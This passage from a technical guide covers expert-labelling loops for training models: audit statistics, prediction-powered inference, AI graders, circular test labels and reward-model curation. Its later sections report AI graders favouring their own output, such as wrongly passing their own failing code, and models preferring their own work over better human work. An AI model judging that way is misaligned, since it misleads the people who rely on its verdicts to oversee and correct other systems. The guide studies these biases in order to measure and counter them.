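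A model's answers during training can also reveal suspect labels. Yang and colleagues tracked the answer a model gave most often to each problem. If that answer stayed the same and became steadily more common, they replaced the label with it, which raised average scores on mathematics tests by 3.6 to 3.9 points. In a loop with experts, it would be safer for one of them to relabel those items blind, because the model's steady answer might be a mistake it has learned.

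#### Keep blind labels in every round

Some of each round's training labels should be blind, and the blind ones should cover the same range of items as the rest. Blind labels from an audit sample can be added to the training set after the audit, but those in the reference set can't.

#### Give corrected items more weight

Corrections identify the model's mistakes, so a team can give them more weight in training than accepted proposals, which mostly repeat what the model already predicts. If experts corrected 40 of 400 labels and each correction counts three times, corrections make up 120 of 480 units of weight, or 25% instead of 10%.

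Giving corrected items too much weight can create new errors. These items are often unusual, so the retrained model may label ordinary items as unusual cases. The team should try several weights, including no extra weight, and compare the resulting models on blind labels that are separate from the reference set.

#### Retrain from a clean starting model

Each round's training should start from the same model, such as the public model the team used in round 1, and use all the current labels. Continuing from the previous round's model takes less compute, but that model may retain mistakes it learned from labels that experts have since corrected. Restarting also lets the team undo a round by leaving out its labels and training again, though it can't remove errors that are still in the labels.

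#### Compare with earlier models

Before using a new model, the team should test it against both the previous model and the best earlier one on the same reference set. If each model is half a point worse than the last, each drop may look too small to matter, but after five rounds the loss is 2.5 points. Yi and colleagues' results make such a slow decline plausible, since a slightly biased verifier can produce early gains that later reverse.

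The team should also compare the models on each important kind of item. It helps to check how many of the previous model's mistakes the new model repeats. If most of the repeated mistakes also appear in the training labels, errors are probably compounding.

#### Decide in advance when to stop

Before the round begins, the team should agree on the signs below and on how large a change counts. People who have just spent weeks on a round will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

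| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The new model is clearly worse than the best earlier one on the reference set | Go back to the earlier model and examine the labels added since |
| Scores rise on labels that experts made with the model's help, but not on blind labels | Stop adding assisted labels until the cause is clear |
| Experts correct fewer labels, but the audit sample shows no fall in the model's error rate | Measure the catch rate with planted errors, and review accepted labels again |
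| One kind of item gets worse two rounds in a row | Have experts label new examples blind and recheck the old labels of that kind |

Rolling back means restoring the training set as well as the model. If the team restores only the model, the next round of training will use the same faulty labels. The team therefore needs to save a copy of the labels, the training settings and the finished model after every round. Experts can recheck the labels from a failed round, and the team can add back the ones that are right.

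## Estimating a model's accuracy from a small expert sample

The simplest way to estimate how often a newly retrained model is wrong is to have experts label an audit sample blind and count the model's errors.

Suppose experts label 1,000 random items and find that the model got 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 4%, and the Wilson formula used earlier for planted errors gives a 95% range of 3.0% to 5.4%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many labels. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters, so 1,000 random items give almost the same precision for a dataset of 100,000 as for one of 10 million.

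### When an audit finds no errors

A model can still make errors even if experts find none in a random sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, or 1,000 wrong labels in 100,000, that chance is 4.9%. If experts find no errors in 300 items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

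| Items audited, no errors found | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies separately to each kind of item, so accuracy on rare kinds is hard to estimate. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a random 1,000 scans will include only about 10 tumours. Even if the model finds all 10, it could still be missing about a quarter of all tumours. These misses would barely raise the overall error rate, because tumours are rare.

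A random sample would need about 30,000 scans to include 300 tumours. Experts can check fewer scans if the sample draws more heavily on those likely to show tumours, such as scans that the model flags or whose radiology reports mention a tumour.

### Correcting for an uneven sample

If experts label a larger share of some groups than others, the sample needs reweighting, because a labelled item represents many more items in some groups than in others. Suppose a model flags 2,000 of 100,000 scans, and experts label one in five of the flagged scans and one in a hundred of the rest. Each labelled scan then represents five scans in the flagged group and 100 in the unflagged group.

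| | Scans | Audited | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 80 false alarms | 5 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 980 | 2 missed tumours | 100 | 200 |

The estimated error rate is 600 / 100,000, or 0.6%. Dividing the 82 errors by the 1,380 audited scans would give 5.9%, almost ten times too high.

The table also gives an estimated recall of about 89%, since the model found about 1,600 real tumours and missed about 200. But this estimate is based on only two missed tumours in the audited sample. The 95% range for the total number missed is about 24 to 720, which gives a recall between 69% and 99%. A team that cares about missed tumours should spend more of its audit on the unflagged scans, starting with those where a miss is most likely.

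Candès and colleagues use a general form of this correction in their method for probably approximately correct labelling. They divide each error by the probability that its item would be audited, so an error in an item with a 1 in 100 chance of being audited counts as 100 errors. The team can choose any probabilities, as long as it knows them and every item has some chance of being audited. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because a single error in an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 1,000 errors to the total.

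### Combining many model labels with few expert ones

A team may want to estimate a quantity such as the share of its scans that show a tumour. Counting the model's labels gives a biased estimate if the model makes more false positives than false negatives, or the reverse. Counting only the expert labels avoids this bias but ignores most of the data.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. For an average or a share, the estimate is:

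average model label on the large set − average of (model label − expert label) on the audit sample

The second term measures how far the model overcounts or undercounts, and subtracting it removes the bias. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

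#### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 100,000 items and marks 12% of them positive. Experts then label another 1,000 random items from the same source. Of these, the experts mark 100 positive and the model marks 120, with 30 false positives and 10 false negatives. The model overcounts by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the share of positives is 12% − 2% = 10%.

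The 95% range is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(variance of (model label − expert label) / *n* + variance of model labels / *N*)

Here *n* is the number of audited items and *N* is the number of items in the large set. The difference between the labels is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.02 and its variance is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396. The variance of the model's labels is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. This gives:

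1.96 × √(0.0396 / 1,000 + 0.1056 / 100,000) = 0.0125

The answer is therefore 10%, give or take 1.25 points. With the expert labels alone, it would be 10%, give or take 1.9 points:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0186

Without the model, getting a range this narrow would take about 2,200 expert labels instead of 1,000. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit sample, so having the model label another million items would barely narrow the range further.

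#### What the method assumes

The method makes no assumption about how good the model is. A poor model makes the range wider but doesn't make it wrong. The method does require three other things:

- The audited items must come from the same population as the rest, or the team must correct for the difference.
- The model must not have trained on the audit labels.
- The expert labels count as correct.

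Because of the second requirement, a loop needs a fresh audit sample once the old one has joined the training set.

#### Giving the model's labels less weight

With a bad enough model, the combined estimate can be less precise than one from the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by multiplying the model's labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.73. It narrows the range from 1.25 points to 1.13 points, which makes the estimate from 1,000 expert labels about as precise as one from 2,700 expert labels without the model.

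The paper describes this tuning as "essentially never worse" than using expert labels alone, but that result applies to large samples. In a small audit, the team has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that tuning then helps only if the model's labels and the expert labels are correlated strongly enough. For normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 audited items and 0.1 for 102. Most useful models would meet this threshold in an audit of several hundred items.

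*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the same correlation, ρ, to calculate how many expert labels an audit needs to reach a given precision. If the model has labelled a very large set, the team needs only 1 − ρ² of the expert labels it would otherwise need. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.64, so the team needs 36% as many. A range of 1 point either way would take about 1,250 expert labels instead of about 3,500.

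### Grading one model with another

The worked example measured how common positive items are, not how accurate the model is. Measuring accuracy the same way requires a cheap guess at whether each of the model's answers is right, which the answers themselves don't provide. A second model, called an AI grader, supplies this guess. SAM 3's AI verifiers, for example, can act as graders.

A grader's raw scores can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, and model B gets the same 84 right plus 10 more. The grader marks a model wrong wherever their answers differ, and here they differ only on questions the grader got wrong. Model A therefore scores 96 and model B scores 90, although their true scores are 88 and 94.

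Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that this reversal happens whenever every model under test correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions the grader gets right, plus some others. Even a grader that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can overestimate one model's accuracy by up to 5 points and underestimate another's by up to 5, so it can't reliably rank two models less than 10 points apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing models is riskier than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model may not work as well for another.

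#### Why the saving stops at half

A team can remove the bias by having experts grade a small random sample and applying prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this could save. They proved that, with any unbiased correction, each expert label does the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many answers the AI grader scores. Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones.

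They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. In that case, the grader can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. Expert labels are needed to correct the grader's mistakes, and the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

The saving is often smaller, and it depends on which mistakes the grader makes. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a grader misjudges 100 of its answers. The grader's verdicts are 90% accurate in every row below.

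| The grader's 100 wrong verdicts | ρ² | Most that each expert label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers, catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 1.8 labels |
| Rejects 50 right answers, accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.25 labels |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | None | 1 label |

The grader in the last row accepts everything, so its verdicts carry no information.

#### When the limit applies

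The limit of two applies when the team draws its items at random and the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. A grader that is more accurate than the model can save more. The limit is four if it makes half as many mistakes as the model, and ten if it makes a fifth as many.

Dorner and colleagues suggest that a grader might be that much better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with SAM 3's finished masks, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. Sampling different kinds of item separately might also help, but in their tests of the strongest models it rarely raised the saving above a factor of two.

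The main experiments used a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot replies that experts had compared in pairs. The factor stayed below two except when the best models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two even when the grader was somewhat better than the model it graded. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but not above two for the strongest models. All of these models are now old, but the limit depends on the gap between grader and model, so it also applies when a newer grader grades an equally new model.

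A loop is likely to run into the limit as its specialised model improves. A general-purpose model may be an excellent grader in round 1, when the specialised model is weak, but save little expert labelling in round 5.

#### Later work on correcting graders

Prediction-powered inference isn't the only way to correct a grader. A team can also measure how often the grader accepts right and wrong answers, then calculate what true share would produce the observed one. The earlier example works the same way. The model there marks 90% of true positives as positive and 3.3% of true negatives, so if *x* is the true share of positives:

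0.12 = 0.9*x* + 0.033(1 − *x*)

This again gives about 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and works out conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise.

A team running a loop usually needs to know whether the new model beats the old one. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this comparison for translation systems. For each text, they took the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. The squared correlation between these differences is approximately the share of human labels that the automatic scores can save. A value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. A team can calculate this from items that people have already scored, then use it to choose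 between automatic graders before paying for a large evaluation. On the translation data, testing both systems on the same texts was generally more efficient than testing them on different ones.

### Can a model take an annotator's place?

A team may want to know whether a model's labels are good enough to replace one person's. The model's accuracy against the majority label isn't enough to decide this, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority. An accuracy of 80% might be poor on one task and better than most people's on another.

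Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave one annotator out.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and how many agree with the person left out.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
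4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a margin. The margin allows for the model being cheaper.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin makes the test more lenient than its name suggests. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because expert labels cost the most. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the model on 90% of items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 75%. The gap of 0.15 is within the 0.2 margin, so with enough items the model would win. That may be acceptable for a cheap first pass, but a team that needs expert quality should choose a smaller margin.

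The researchers tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features, such as an irregular border. A team should therefore test each kind of label separately.

The test works badly when each annotator labels only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, which was too few to show whether the model beat any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the panel instead of each person. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may grow by no more than 10%, so a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60,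 for example, may fall no lower than 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and with the best of five prompts they passed in 95. A team that tries several prompts should confirm the best one on new items, because the best of five will score well partly by luck.

Like the comparison of SAM 3's verifiers with people, both tests count a mistake as correct if most annotators make it. Weak annotators also make a model look good by comparison, so Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree. They suggest a margin below 0.1 and more items when agreement is low. A loop should use blind labels for either test.

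### "As often as humans agree with each other"

Developers often say that a grader agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* about the Universal Verifier, a system developed at Microsoft. It checks whether an AI agent that operates a web browser has completed its task, such as finding the cheapest car that meets a list of requirements. A language model writes scoring criteria for the task, picks out the screenshots relevant to each one, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

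At least two annotators from an outside company judged each of 106 attempts by an agent. They first judged without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasons and could change their minds. The paper reports a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and people on whether the task succeeded, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between two people. But the 0.58 is based on the judgements people gave after seeing the verdict, and their first judgements give a different result.

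| Did the agent succeed? | Verifier and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, before seeing the verdict | 79% | 80% |
| Kappa, before seeing the verdict | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The claim is true of raw agreement but not of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The verifier and people both reject most attempts, so they would often agree by chance. Before seeing the verifier's verdict, people judged about 28% of the attempts successful, while the verifier accepted about 14% (both figures are recalculated from the published error rates). The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that people had judged successful.

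Even the first judgements weren't fully blind, because the annotators worked from the verifier's scoring criteria. The verifier was also compared with the annotators' combined verdict, which is usually more reliable than a single annotator's and so easier to agree with.

The verifier may still have been right in many of the disagreements. After seeing its reasons, people changed 34 judgements about success, 33 of them to match the verifier. One annotator had accepted an agent's choice of car, then learned from the verifier's reasons that the search results included a cheaper one. Some of the other changes may have come from over-reliance on the verifier. To separate genuine corrections from over-reliance, a team could ask new experts to settle each disagreement without telling them which verdict came from the verifier.

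Other results are more reliable. The verifier accepted only 5% of the attempts that people had first judged failures. On the separate question of how well the agent had carried out the steps, the verifier's kappa with people's first judgements was 0.43, about the same as between two people.

A verifier with these error rates could be useful for choosing training examples, where accepting a failure does more harm than discarding a success. It would be much less useful for measuring the agent's success rate. If people's first judgements are correct, its raw verdicts would give an estimate half the true rate. Prediction-powered inference could correct that bias, but ρ² is only about 0.18, so using the verifier would reduce the number of expert labels needed by less than a fifth.

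## Test labels influenced by the model under test

An audit measures a model's accuracy only if the experts' labels are independent of the model's labels. An evaluation is circular when the model, or a similar one, helped to produce the test labels. This can happen in four ways.

| How a model influences the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| It writes the test labels | It scores 100% if it repeats its own answers, including the wrong ones |
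| Experts review its suggestions | Each mistake they accept counts as a right answer |
| A related model writes or suggests the labels | Mistakes that both models make can count as right answers |
| A model chooses the test items | The labels may be right, but the items may be easier or harder than usual |

Two models are related if, for example, they come from the same developer or one trained on the other's output. Related models are common in a data flywheel, where a small specialised model may have trained on the output of a large general one.

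The choice of test items can raise or lower a model's score. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo. Its labels record what a sentence reveals about the speaker, such as being a child or a vegetarian. The researchers deliberately picked about twice as many items on which a model disagreed with the existing label as items on which it agreed. On this subset, the best of four models reached an F1 of only 0.44 for "child". On the larger set from which the subset was drawn, F1 exceeded 0.7, partly because that set had a larger share of positive examples.

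A team raises a model's score if it discards items as "ambiguous" because the model and the experts disagreed on them. For example, if the model gets 900 of 1,000 items right and the team drops 50 of the 100 errors, the measured accuracy rises from 90% to 900 / 950, or 94.7%.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Suppose a model is right on 80% of items, and experts who see its labels catch 40% of its mistakes. They accept the other 60%, so the measured accuracy is:

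80% + 0.6 × 20% = 92%

With 100 test items, the 95% range is about 85% to 96%. With 10,000 items, it is 91.5% to 92.5%. More labels reduce random error but not the bias, which is the same in every batch, so the range narrows around the wrong number.

The score can also rise when the model hasn't improved. If the experts come to trust the model and catch only 20% of its mistakes, its measured accuracy rises to 96%.

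Circular labels can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no items and the experts accept 120 of the model's 200 mistakes, so it scores 920. A rival model is right on 850 items, including 100 of those 120. It loses 100 points where its right answers conflict with the accepted mistakes, and gains 20 where it makes the same mistakes:

850 − 100 + 20 = 770

The rival scores 77% and the first model 92%, although the rival is really five points better.

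### The MIT experiment

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (July 2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara at MIT measured how far suggestions can raise a model's score. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on 400 quotes from recorded community conversations, half about vaccine decisions in New York and half about local issues in Boston. Five people read each quote and chose the themes that applied, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for getting vaccinated. A theme became a label for the quote if at least three of the five chose it.

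One group labelled the New York quotes without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, each in a different form:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, with a heading that attributed the tags to AI
- labels already highlighted on the answer form

The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. The aided groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the difference. They felt more confident but failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the unaided group.

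The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose, at three levels of agreement.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Requiring more annotators to agree didn't remove the influence, because all five had seen the same suggestions. Telling people the suggestions came from AI also made little difference.

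The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against those of the unaided and the aided annotators. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. Llama, also unchanged, scored 0.44 and 0.79.

The increase varied between labels. F1 stayed at 0.81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" but rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships". The score had more room to rise on labels where people and the model had disagreed at first, which are also the labels where a team most needs an unbiased test.

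The influence would also have changed a conclusion about the community. Unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccine decision on data, making data the least common personal motivation. With GPT-4's list, annotators found 19 such quotes, and data tied for second most common.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that the task was deliberately ambiguous and that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than specialists. They leave tests with experts and simpler tasks to later work. The closest evidence on experts comes from the small prostate study described earlier, in which two oncologists' outlines became more alike after they edited a program's proposals.

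The effect is probably much smaller when the answers are clear. In Wang and colleagues' experiment at Meta, trained annotators were right about 96% of the time whether or not they saw a model's answers. If fewer than 4% of the test labels are wrong, the errors can't change a model's measured accuracy by more than 4 points.

### When the suggestions are right

A higher score on aided labels may be accurate, because a suggestion can draw annotators' attention to things they would have overlooked. In the MIT experiment, the unaided annotators may have missed the 15 extra quotes labelled as being about data, or GPT-4 may have used the label too freely. We can't tell which from the experiment, because its standard was the majority vote of five crowdworkers on a task where agreement between people was low to medium.

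WhoSaidIt offers some evidence that human annotators miss labels. Gao and colleagues compared Duolingo's original human labels with revised ones. The original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but their recall was often only about 0.5. In one case, the annotators had missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", and a model correctly applied it.

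The recall figure makes the original annotators look more careless than they were. The researchers had picked extra items on which a model disagreed with the old labels, so mistakes were unusually common. They had also changed the guide. For example, the definition of "adult" now covered professional and financial responsibilities, so leaving that label off a sentence about a job could count as an oversight even if the annotator had followed the old guide.

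*Digital Guardians* and Ye and colleagues' study of medical calculations, both described earlier, give stronger evidence. In both, people who relabelled the disputed items without seeing the model's answer agreed with the model more often than with the existing label, so always siding with the existing label would also give a wrong score.

### Blind adjudication of disagreements

A team can find out who is right by asking independent experts to judge the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model:

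1. Collect blind labels and the model's labels for the same items.
2. Take a random sample of the items on which they differ.
3. Give these items to experts who produced neither set of labels. Show the two labels in random order and in the same format, and allow the answers "both are defensible" and "neither".
4. Include some items on which the two labels agree. Have the experts label these from scratch.

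It is safer, though slower, to have the experts label the disputed items from scratch too. A persuasive wrong label can mislead them even if they don't know where it came from. They may also recognise the model's work by its style, such as unusually smooth outlines.

Suppose a model matches the blind labels on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, a score of 80%. New experts judge 100 of the 200 disagreements and side with the model in 45. At that rate, the model was right on about 90 of the 200, which raises its estimated accuracy to 89%. The Wilson interval for 45 out of 100 is 36% to 55%, which puts the accuracy between about 87% and 91%.

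If the team stopped there, the estimate would be too high. Judging only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it, because the team never looks for mistakes that the model and the blind labels share. Suppose the experts also relabel 100 of the 800 agreed items and find 3 shared mistakes. At that rate, all 800 would contain 24, which lowers the estimate to 866 / 1,000, or 86.6%.

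### AI graders that favour their own output

An AI grader can make a test circular even if no model influenced the reference labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

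Hiding the models' names does not fix self-preference. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. The models were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

Counting how often each model ranked its own answers above its competitors' would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also placed them second on average. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but they placed them higher than the other models did.

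This study can't show whose ranking was more accurate, because the doctors' review is unfinished. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using requirements that software can check, such as whether a program passes a test. When code failed a test, most graders were more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often for its own code as for unrelated models' code, although it judged 97% of all the tests correctly. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 graders favoured their own work, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. On medical conversations, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

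#### How much is really self-preference?

Some of a model's measured bias towards its own answers may be uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader chose the replacement just as often, it wasn't favouring itself.

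They applied this check to four earlier experiments. Uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the results stayed statistically significant. For Llama 4 Scout on reading questions, the apparent bias of 35% shrank to 6.5 percentage points. Most of the models were older and weaker than those in the medical study.

Uncertainty could also explain part of the Qwen results in that study. The Qwen models' answers ranked near the bottom, so a Qwen model that ranked answers at random would, on average, place its own higher. Uncertainty can't explain the results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, because their answers ranked well above the middle and random ranking would place them lower.

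The size of the effect also depends on the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the grader's own model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Nine of its 12 comparisons between Qwen-based models showed a preference for a related model, which is suggestive but could be due to chance.

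#### Models and human work

A preference for AI output over expert work would be a more serious problem, because the loop relies on experts to correct the model. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing charts and planning research. Graders apply the standard the group expects of its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). After a second round of tests in November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A team that let such a model settle disagreements with its experts could replace good labels with worse ones while the model's test score rose.

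*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that AI graders also shift their scores towards an earlier score they can see, and that a warning didn't help in the case tested. A team should therefore leave earlier scores out of the grader's instructions.

### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is a blind reference set, and its main drawback is the expert time it takes. At the speeds Bassi and colleagues measured for scans with only small tumours, outlining 200 scans by hand would take about 53 hours, compared with 10 hours for correcting a model's outlines.

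Blind first answers, described earlier, also keep the model from influencing the expert's first label, but they save no time on it. In WhoSaidIt, one annotator per language labelled the items independently. A senior expert then checked a random selection of items and some of those where the annotator and a model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

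The final WhoSaidIt labels may still slightly favour the models, since Gao and colleagues don't describe the senior expert's review as blind. GPT-4o had also influenced the guide, because language experts wrote the new rules using its summaries of patterns in up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per language. There is no obvious sign that this favoured models related to GPT-4o, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4.1 on six of the nine attributes. A team can check for such an effect by scoring its model on both the first and the final labels.

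Using a different model family for the suggestions takes less expert time, but the team has to run a second model, and its suggestions may be worse. It also only partly solves the problem. In the MIT experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against the unaided annotators', so the two models shared many labels that people hadn't chosen. A test built on GPT-4's suggestions would probably have favoured Llama too.

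Using a panel of AI graders from several model families can reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders reduced it without lowering accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. The vote also requires five times as many verdicts as using a single grader. Measuring the remaining bias still requires blind expert labels on a random sample.

If a team can't label its whole test set blind, it can have different experts label the same random 100 items with and without suggestions, and report the model's score against both sets of labels. For small tumours, this would take about 32 hours. A gap between the scores could arise because experts relied too much on the suggestions or because the suggestions helped them catch things they had missed, and blind adjudication can distinguish the two. The team should repeat the comparison every few rounds, because the gap can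 grow as experts come to trust the model.

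## Loops that train and oversee AI systems

Most of the loops described so far label things such as scans and neurons, but others label an AI system's own answers. The right label for an answer is often harder to know. For example, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a long program is safe to run, whereas a radiologist can check an outline against the scan.

Reviewers' labels also affect what the AI system does next, whereas a radiologist's labels don't change the tumour. Developers train the system to produce the kind of answer that reviewers approve of, so answers that reviewers approve by mistake become more common.

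### Guiding millions of labels with a small verified set

Preference data record which of two answers to the same question is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score, and developers then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

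If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI built reward models from 40 million comparisons in public datasets. The existing labels were unreliable. In an early test, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the training data barely improved the results.

The team ran eight rounds on about a million of the comparisons:

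1. Annotators verify a small set of comparisons, with help from search engines and language models. These are the "gold" labels.
2. The team trains a reward model on labels that language models produced and tests it on the gold set.
3. For each gold comparison, software finds similar unverified ones. It takes eight if the reward model got the gold comparison wrong, and one to four if it got it right, depending on its confidence.
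4. Several language models label the new comparisons. Their instructions include up to eight similar gold comparisons as examples.

Models then sorted the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human help. One of these models, a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, served as a check on the others. The final training set contained 26 million comparisons.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. That comes to roughly 100,000 comparisons, or less than half a percent of the final set, although Liu and colleagues say elsewhere only that the number was below 500,000. Each comparison cost between 10 and 70 cents.

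#### Human, AI and combined curation

The table shows the average benchmark score of reward models trained on differently curated data.

| Curation | After one round | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Models only | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| People and models | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| People and models, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 77.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, human guidance had added about 5 points. Reversing the rejected labels added another 4 points when people had guided the process but almost nothing when models had worked alone, probably because those models often rejected correct labels. The models-only version also reused comparisons that the human-guided loop had collected, so the benefit of the human work may be larger. Scores moved by a point or more between some neighbouring rounds, so small differences in the table mean little.

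Annotators also improved the reward model more when they had help. In a separate one-round experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and chatbots as well.

Another comparison in the paper is much weaker, because the annotators had used language models to produce the gold labels. On objective questions, Liu and colleagues found that models alone agreed with these labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and models guided by people and similar gold examples 93%. Mistakes that people and models shared would count as correct, so this circular evaluation can't show that the combination is more accurate than unaided people.

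The best model trained on the 26 million comparisons has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model averaged 73.8, despite being almost nine times as large. A committee of the language models used for labelling averaged 86.0, about the same as the small model. The committee was better on two tests of factual and logical correctness but worse at predicting which answers people prefer.

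These results provide the least evidence about answers that people can't judge. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. The language models classified about three quarters of the comparisons as objective.

### Critics that point out flaws

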